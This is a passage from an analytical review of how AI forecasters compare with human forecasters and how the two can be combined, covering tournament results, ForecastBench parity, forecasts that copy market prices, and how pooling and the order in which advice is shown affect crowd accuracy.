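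| Task | Solved without AI, after having AI help | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved repeat | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they removed this bias by first giving everyone a short test without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

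How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the repeat, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI. The few who had access and didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Neither group used the AI, so those who chose not to were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same may be true of those who asked for hints rather than answers.

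*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found the same pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with help overstated how well they would do alone. A forecaster with a good record could likewise have lost some skill without anyone noticing while the assistant was still available.

Using AI does not always weaken people's skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss, and another with school pupils in which a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm caused by an ordinary chatbot. It also describes a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes over the same period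 could explain some or all of that fall.

None of these studies tested forecasting. Liu and colleagues measured performance minutes after 10 to 15 minutes of practice, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts. Forecasters might be more vulnerable than people solving fractions because they often wait months to learn that they were wrong. But an experienced forecaster may lose less from a little missed practice than someone still learning. To settle this, researchers would have to take AI away from regular users for a while and compare their forecasts with those of similar people who had worked without it.

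### Types of people or types of situation?

A forecasting platform could try to recruit Cyborgs if Automators and Cyborgs are lasting types of people. But if the same person behaves differently with another question, tool or deadline, the platform would do better to change those conditions.

The best evidence for lasting differences between people concerns whether they consult AI at all. In the city-manager game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 students could see advice labelled as coming from a personal AI only if they typed a code within a few seconds. Over two rounds with a four-character code, 28 students never saw the advice, 12 saw it once and 29 saw it both times. If every student had had the same chance of seeing it each time, the numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. Over all ten rounds that required a code, 20 students never saw the advice.

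But convenience mattered too. Students obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one. Some who tried ran out of time, and fatigue may also have contributed, since the longer codes always came later. Wu and colleagues likewise found that people asked for more help when it cost less.

Once people have the advice, the weight they give it seems to depend less on who they are. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's general beliefs about AI were related to how often they requested its advice, but how far they followed it was largely unrelated to their attitudes, habits, age or education. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found something similar with geopolitical questions. People said they preferred human advice on politics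 and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much either kind persuaded them. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser seemed.

Distrust of algorithms also varies with circumstances. Logg and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was still more accurate than they were. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) note that feedback on outcomes has reduced people's preference for algorithms in some forecasting tasks and increased it in others, possibly because researchers measured preference in different ways.

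The evidence on skill is no clearer. In the SAGE trial, among forecasters who saw model forecasts, only the more skilled beat the control group, but in the chatbot experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, skill made no detectable difference. Researchers have not yet followed the same forecasters across different tools and subjects for long enough to show who, if anyone, consistently uses AI well.

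Changing the tool can change how people use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when they received feedback on how their recent use of it affected their own practice. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them became Cyborgs, compared with nine of the 42 who had ordinary models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who would otherwise have been Automators had no answers to copy, and their average Brier score was 0.149, about the same as that of people with no AI. Almost everyone disliked the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

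## The view that the human forecaster now adds little

In Ming's pilot, the AI models alone were more accurate than the people who consulted them were on average. Results like this have led some forecasters to ask what a person adds to an AI's forecast. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close to doing so, and that it is unclear how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

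De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had expected people to keep an advantage in judgment. But people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI forecaster can do a week's research in half an hour, so it needs fewer shortcuts. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

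AI forecasters could also replace people without being more accurate. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Most institutions would choose an equally accurate AI forecaster on cost alone.

### Ten AI forecasters against ten professionals

Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with a team of ten professionals in six contests since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot could not join the team through lucky answers to the 99. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

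On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability/professional team's probability)

If the professionals gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score about −21. Equal probabilities score 0, and a positive score means the bots did better. The table shows the average score in each contest. For scale, the last column converts that average into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 80%.

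| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability if professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 80% |

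The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. Two equally accurate teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time, but this does not prove that the teams are equal. The interval is wide enough that the professionals could be ahead by as much as they would be if they gave outcomes 80% and the bots gave them 75%. The earlier scores are not perfectly comparable, since the bot "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. But chance is unlikely to explain the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

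The best individual professionals are still ahead of the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. In the spring they had taken nine of the top ten, but the bot team was already close to the professional team. The bots therefore seem to have gained more from pooling their forecasts than the professionals did, which would make sense if the bots' errors differed more from one another.

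A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. In the spring, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well and that larger teams did worse, with the decline levelling off at around 50 bots. Most of the additional bots were less accurate, and taking the median cannot correct a mistake that most of the team makes.

The contests also suggest that people and bots have different strengths. In the spring, the professionals did better on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, while the bots did better on numerical ones, though the comparison included only 21 numerical questions. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of all questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more.

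### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, open to people and AI forecasters. An AI won it for the first time in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring, people had taken the first two places and Preseen's system had come third. Alexander reports that during the summer contest, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI only a 15% chance of winning.

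A single win across about 50 questions is weak evidence, because luck has a large effect on who comes first. Partway through the summer, only two of the people and two of the AI forecasters from the spring's top ten were there again, and one of Preseen's systems had fallen to about 40th. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. Still, AI forecasters held five of the top ten places on 20 August, which is harder to attribute to luck than one win.

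De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the people in these contests may have done so too. If they did, the contests partly compared people using AI with AI alone. A tie would then be stronger evidence that human forecasters add little than a tie with people working unaided.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI forecasters 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of riots. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus and three other forecasting sites. The two halves count equally.

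The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones, so the institute adjusts every Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. For market questions, difficulty is the squared error of the market price (or the site's crowd forecast) on the day the forecasts were due. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using forecasters who answered some of the same questions. The institute can thus compare an AI system with the superforecasters through a chain of other models that answered overlapping sets of questions.

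In 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters had 0.081. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably reached parity. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but their lead over the best AI system, Cassi AI's, could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though their p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 are weaker evidence for parity. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

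The human benchmark here is the superforecasters' median, which is a crowd forecast. A system that matches it is probably more accurate than most individual superforecasters.

### Good Judgment's objections

A week or so later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the finding on several grounds. The institute was comparing AI systems that improve every few months with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. Those people had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better by discussing questions and revising their answers. Many questions, even some of the market questions, also favour machines because they depend on looking up data. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

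The institute had already conceded part of the first objection. In its July announcement, it warned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also said a new round with superforecasters would follow in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-off round would "reset the clock". On the choice of questions, the institute argues that Cassi's result on market questions is significant because those questions often require judgment about unusual events. The institute's published caveats do not cover teamwork.

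Metaculus can answer the first objection better than the institute can, because the professionals in its contests forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season. In July 2026, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and pointed out that the professionals had won every contest by a large margin. Metaculus later published the spring and summer results, in which the margin almost disappeared.

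The objection about teamwork is stronger, and it also applies to Metaculus, where the professional "team" forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, calculated afterwards. Teamwork made forecasters more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, so a team of superforecasters that discussed its forecasts for weeks might still beat the best AI systems. Good Judgment says language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but it calls the sample small and sells the superforecasters' services.

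### Forecasts that repeat the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives systems on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of it.

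Market prices are accurate because they combine the research and private knowledge of many traders, so a forecaster who copies them gets a good Brier score without knowing anything about the subject. But anyone who can already see the price learns nothing from the forecast, and it may even mislead them. Suppose Ana sees a market price of 0.92 for a rate cut and asks an AI forecaster for a second opinion. If the AI copies the price, she may take the agreement as confirmation and become more confident than the evidence warrants.

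*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 ForecastBench forecasts, tests whether a forecaster adds anything by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market.

| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 |
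| Someone who repeats the price on the day forecasts are due | 0 |
| Someone who repeats the ten-day-old price | about +0.008 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus says they did worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The entries compare a little better with the older price. About a quarter of those on the published leaderboard scored higher than they would have by copying it.

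Among 527 entries, a few will look good by luck, and once Dominus allowed for this, none beat the market convincingly. Dominus still takes the results for Cassi and the superforecasters seriously, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it scored well on the same benchmark, probably on many of the same questions. But the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 market questions, so neither result is secure.

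Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently. Dominus' results suggest that Cassi's system does more than copy market prices, since copying could not have produced its score. For some other leading entries, between 40% and 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. This does not prove that they copied it, because half the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any two good forecasters will nearly agree on those questions.

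The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", and another moved towards the crowd's view. Their score therefore measures what they added to the market prices rather than how well they could have forecast without them.

ForecastBench also runs some simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus reports the results on an index where always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged. These models had no access to news, so the result is weak evidence about the best AI forecasters, but it shows that an AI, like a person, can make good advice worse by adjusting it.

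Trading profits would be better evidence that an AI's forecasts contain information the market price does not, because nobody can make money by agreeing with the price. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The profits may have come partly from speed, since an AI can check hundreds of small markets for obvious mistakes that a person would not have time to find.

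### What happened in chess

Chess is the usual example of a skill in which people first worked well with machines and then became unnecessary. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person using a chess program could still beat a program playing alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to analyse and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. But the programs kept improving, and eventually a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake.

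The formula for the best weight to give advice shows when a person's forecast would stop improving on an AI's. Suppose someone combines the two forecasts using the best fixed weights, and neither forecast is biased. If the correlation between their errors is r, the person's forecast helps as long as its average squared error is less than 1/r² times the AI's. Beyond that, the best weight for the person's forecast is zero.

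| Correlation between their errors | Reduction in error from averaging, if they are equally accurate | Person stops helping when their squared error reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 4 times the AI's |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.6 times the AI's |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.2 times the AI's |

A person who is only as accurate as the AI, or somewhat less accurate, can still improve the forecast. How much they add depends on how different their errors are. If people do their research by asking the AI, their errors become more correlated with the AI's and they add less, even if their own accuracy improves.

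These figures assume that someone chooses the weights well, which people often fail to do. In both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Ming's Cyborgs beat the average of the AI models, but there were only nine of them, too few to show that others could do the same.

AI may also never outperform people at forecasting as clearly as it does at chess. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that such events involve a lot of unavoidable uncertainty and that good forecasters are already near the limit of how well anyone can predict them. In chess, nothing on the board is hidden, and there was much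 more room to improve on human play. Alexander generally disagrees with them but has found no decisive answer to this argument, and he expects the next two years to settle the question.

Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, people may add little to an AI's forecast. When two forecasters are both near the limit of what can be predicted, most of their remaining error comes from surprises that neither could have foreseen. Their errors are therefore highly correlated, so averaging their forecasts improves accuracy only slightly. A person would not be much worse than the AI, but an institution that already had the AI's forecast would have little reason to pay for the person's.

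### What a person can still contribute

People know things that nobody has published. A manager may know that a project is behind schedule, or a diplomat that talks are going badly, and an AI forecaster cannot find this out by searching the web. Tournaments provide little evidence of how much such knowledge is worth, because their questions usually concern public events that anyone can research, so the argument for its value rests mostly on common sense. That argument supports asking the manager what is happening, which is different from asking for a probability.

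People can also decide what to forecast. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision-makers and argues that benchmarks ignore the work of formulating the right questions. De Neufville thinks that producing accurate probabilities may now be easier than using them well, since decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that. But these arguments hardly show that a person must choose the questions or explain the forecasts. Good Judgment already uses AI to help generate questions, and an AI forecaster can explore many more alternatives than a panel of people.

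The human advantage is clearer on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these questions in about 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind superforecasters on them, though they had no recent measurements. To get some, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. People may also have reason to distrust AI forecasts about AI progress.

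A person can also dissent when the AI and the market agree. Good Judgment's main evidence is a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, which ended in a cut, superforecasters put the chance of one at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. Good Judgment adds that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards expecting interest rates to stop rising, but superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

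These cases show that superforecasters sometimes know better than the market, but there are few of them, and Good Judgment chose the cases. The gain in September 2025 was small. A forecast of 0.92 has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens, so the superforecasters' certainty improved their score by less than 0.01. If the cut had not happened, they would have scored 1, the worst possible score. Disagreeing with the market is valuable only if forecasters are right often enough to make up for the times they are wrong, which takes many forecasts to establish. The superforecasters' lead over market prices on ForecastBench is broader evidence, although it comes from 2024.

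### When everyone copies the best forecaster

If AI forecasters are as good as the best crowds, people who only want an accurate number should probably copy one. If everyone copies the same forecaster, the crowd is only as good as that forecaster, and adding people cannot improve it.

Whether this is a loss depends on how good the crowd was before. In the earlier example, each of the 100 unaided forecasters has an error variance of 1, and their mean has an error variance of 0.208. Suppose an AI forecaster also has an error variance of 0.208. If all 100 people copy it, each person's error variance falls by about 79%, but the crowd forecast becomes no more accurate. If they keep their own forecasts, each person remains much less accurate than the AI, but averaging the crowd's mean with the AI's forecast lowers the error variance to 0.156, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two forecasts'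 errors.

Copying could also make the AI less accurate. The system in the Financial Times test used Polymarket and a tracker of futures prices as starting points. Those prices are informative because traders bring their own research and knowledge to the market. If traders begin to follow AI forecasts, an AI's mistake can move the price, and the next time the AI consults the market, it will treat its own mistake as independent evidence.

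## Does the order of advice and the method of pooling decide the outcome?

A forecasting team can show an AI's probability to every member before they answer, or it can collect their forecasts first and then average in the AI's number. If this choice matters enough, showing the AI's probability first could make individual members more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate, while adding it afterwards could improve the combined forecast.

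### The same number, shown first or added later

Suppose three people forecast 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for an event that then happens, and an AI forecasts 0.7. If all three see the AI's forecast and move halfway towards it, they answer 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, which average 0.65. If they never see it and a coordinator averages their mean of 0.6 with the AI's 0.7, the crowd forecast is also 0.65. But seeing the AI's forecast reduces the average squared error of the individual forecasts from 0.187 to 0.129, while adding it later leaves those forecasts unchanged.

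The order of advice therefore makes no difference to the crowd's forecast if people give the AI the same weight as the coordinator would. But a large crowd should usually give the AI less weight than a person forecasting alone, because pooling has already removed most of the crowd's private error.

The table uses the same 100 unaided forecasters as before, whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. The AI's errors have a variance of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with theirs. If people see the AI's forecast, each gives it the weight that makes their own forecast most accurate (67%). If the coordinator adds it afterwards, the coordinator gives it the weight that makes the crowd's forecast most accurate (29%).

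| Measure | No AI | AI shown first | AI added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error | 1.000 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Spread | 0.792 | 0.088 | 0.792 |
| Error correlation | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Crowd error | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.147 |

When people see the AI's forecast first, they all use it sensibly and become much more accurate, but their combined forecast is less accurate than with no AI. If the coordinator instead adds the same forecast afterwards, the crowd's error falls by about 29%. The order matters much less for a team of three. Its error falls from 0.467 to 0.274 if the members see the AI's forecast, and to 0.241 if the coordinator adds it.

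The figures are invented, and the advantage of adding the AI later depends on the coordinator choosing a good weight. A coordinator who gave the AI a weight of 67% would also get a crowd error of 0.245. Adding the AI as one more forecaster would do little, because one forecast among 101 hardly moves the median. People who act on their own forecasts, as investors do, gain nothing from a better crowd forecast that they never see.

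### When the AI received the advice

In an early comparison of the two procedures, people advised the AI instead of the reverse. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) used 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. In the second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast each question three times. After each forecast, the researchers gave the model the median human forecast, warned it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and asked it to reconsider.

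After the models saw the human median forecast, GPT-4's average Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The paper reports gains of 17 to 28%, although the rounded scores imply a little more for Claude 2. Both models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from that median, as one would hope. But averaging each model's original forecast with the human median gave a score of 0.12, significantly better than either model's revised forecasts.

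The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They also compared the average with the models' revised forecasts rather than with the human median alone, so the result does not show that the models improved on the people. Most importantly, the result concerns how two models from 2023 used human advice. It is plausible that people would also do worse than a simple average when they receive an AI's advice, since they often give advice the wrong weight too, but this is only an analogy.

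### Separate judgments from people and AI

The closest test on people is *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. They judged questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was fake, or whether a defendant would be rearrested. Some had seen an AI's advice and others had not. From the unaided answers, the researchers calculated what would have happened if a person and the AI had answered separately, with a second person deciding whenever the two disagreed.

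Keeping the judgments separate was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who saw the advice tended to stick to their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. Separate judgments were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, the advantage would disappear with an AI that was right about 53% of the time.

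Part of the benefit may come from the extra person, because the researchers compared the procedure with one person who had seen advice. The procedure always gives the same answer as a majority vote among two people and the AI, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Also, most of the judgments were about present facts, and all were yes/no answers rather than probabilities.

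Combining separate human and AI judgments can improve accuracy even when the AI is more accurate than the people. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three versions of the Llama 2 language model to choose which of two summaries of a published experiment gave its real result. They then combined the answers, giving more weight to confident ones. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but adding a person improved every team of models. A person and a model also did better together than two models did. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. A team that wants this benefit therefore needs to know how confident people are, which forecasters already report when they give probabilities.

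Doctors and AI can complement each other in the same way. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled separate diagnoses from physicians and five language models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding one model to a group of doctors substantially improved accuracy, because doctors often knew the answer when the AI failed.

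None of these tests measured how showing the AI's answer affects a crowd. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the wisdom of the crowd, as in the table above. Their own experiment used prediction markets, which mix the two procedures because traders bring separate information but see a price that others have already moved. People and simple trading programs bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The mixed markets matched or beat markets of programs alone in most fields, but not in marketing or education. With only five findings per field, one surprising result could change which type of market did better.

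### Choosing an AI that makes different mistakes

Whichever procedure a team uses, the AI adds more if its errors differ from the team's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI whose accuracy they don't know exactly. For forecasts of a quantity, their condition is:

γ < δh

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, which measures how strongly they err together. The term δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and h is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the errors are unrelated, γ is zero, and giving a little weight to any AI known to be informative should improve the forecast. If the errors are strongly related, the AI has to be much better or the person much worse before a gain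 is certain.

Byun and Wilder then tried to make a model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. When they told it to argue against the expected view, the correlation between its errors and those of people forecasting the results of 43 survey experiments fell from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, with their squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly lower error than under the ordinary instructions, 0.0049 instead of 0.0051. The recalibrated human forecasts alone had an error of 0.0052.

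This was the only attempt that made the correlation negative. On ForecastBench questions, the same instruction lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50 but hardly improved the combined forecast. Those figures are hard to interpret because the human forecasts have a squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that people would get on yes/no questions by always answering 0.5.

Using different models is a more direct way to get different errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work for the forecasting company Mantic, asked in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* which five AI forecasts a team should average if it can use only five. They tested all 101 possible combinations of five models, using each model up to three times, on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters.

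The best combination used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and measured how much lower the best remaining combination scored. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the score fell by about 1.7 points without Grok 4 and about 0.6 without the specially trained model. It fell by less than 0.1 when they removed only GPT-5 or only Gemini 3 Pro, because the two gave such similar forecasts that one could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

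Combining different models helps only when they are similarly accurate. In the first study in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the median of 12 models had a Brier score of 0.20, close to the human crowd's 0.19 but worse than GPT-4's 0.15. Several of the other models were no better than always answering 50%, and variety could not make up for that. The models also shared a bias towards "yes". Their median forecast was 60%, although only 14 of the 31 events happened.

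Aitchison and colleagues' exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. They give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best of 101 combinations on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score. A team should test its choice of models on new questions before relying on it.

### When models exchange reasons

Averaging uses only the forecasters' numbers, but forecasters can also read one another's reasons and answer again, which may have helped the teams in the Good Judgment Project. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on groups of three models, using 202 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of all three, and then forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one of these models.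 The models in a group received either the same background facts or different ones.

The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same facts | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
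| Different models, different facts | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, same facts | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different facts | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Exchanging reasons improved the different models' forecasts by about 4% but did not improve the copies' forecasts. Only one of the four tests gave a significant result, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. However, the contrast between different models and copies is somewhat stronger than that result suggests. When models had the same facts, the changes in the two kinds of group differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the uncertainty implied by the paper's figures.

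Schneider and Schramm had expected models to gain most when each knew something the others did not. But the extra facts did not make even the first forecasts significantly more accurate, so the experiment could not properly test that idea. Models in groups given the same facts may have gained by noticing weaknesses in one another's reasoning.

Small models forecasting the 2026 football World Cup also gained from discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a chat and asked them to agree on probabilities for the winners of 12 tournament groups and 32 knockout matches. The models could not search for news, and their training data ended before the tournament draw. Their agreed forecasts were more accurate than the average of the same three models' first forecasts, though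 the effect was small (0.29 standard deviations). Pooling four agreed forecasts beat pooling 12 independent ones on 31 of the 44 events.

After discussion, the pooled forecasts did not differ significantly from Polymarket's prices, but 44 events are too few to show that they were equally good. Google's model alone did better than the groups, though nobody could have known beforehand that it would. The evidence that copies of one model gain nothing in forecasting comes from Schneider and Schramm, because Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested copies only on other tasks.

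AI can also relay reasons between people. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had 25 to 30 basketball fans discuss games online while AI agents passed points from one conversation to another. The fans picked correctly in 62% of 50 games against a bookmaker's handicap, which should make each game a coin toss. The result could be luck (p = 0.059), and the study had no comparison group working without the agents, so their contribution is unknown.

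### What people see when AI advisers disagree

Many people now compare the answers of several AI models themselves instead of leaving the pooling to a coordinator. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) model this situation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, assuming that each adviser independently has the same probability of answering a yes/no question correctly. As the number of advisers grows, the majority becomes more reliable, but the chance that at least two advisers dissent also grows. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but the person sees at least two dissent in 61% of cases.

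Good advisers often disagree, and a narrow majority among them is weak evidence. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will split 3–2 on about 44% of questions. When they do, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's three.

When five independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. Suppose that on half the questions they all repeat the same source, which is also right 70% of the time. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and when all five agree they are right only 74% of the time. The person sees the same unanimous answer in both cases but learns far less from it when the advisers share a source. Spiro measured an error correlation of 0.77 between models, which is one reason to suspect that agreement among real AI advisers is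 often similarly weak evidence.

People seem prone to what economists call correlation neglect, which is treating several reports as independent evidence when they come partly from one source. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler and colleagues in which both individuals and small groups often made this mistake when interpreting misleading signals. Ana would make it if she took an AI forecast copied from the market price as independent confirmation of that price.

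Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people react to several AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. In the main experiment, 260 people each answered 50 questions, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right exactly 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

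Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, people were right 73.7% of the time with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split 3–2, people became no more accurate after seeing the advice, as one might expect if such a split contains little information.

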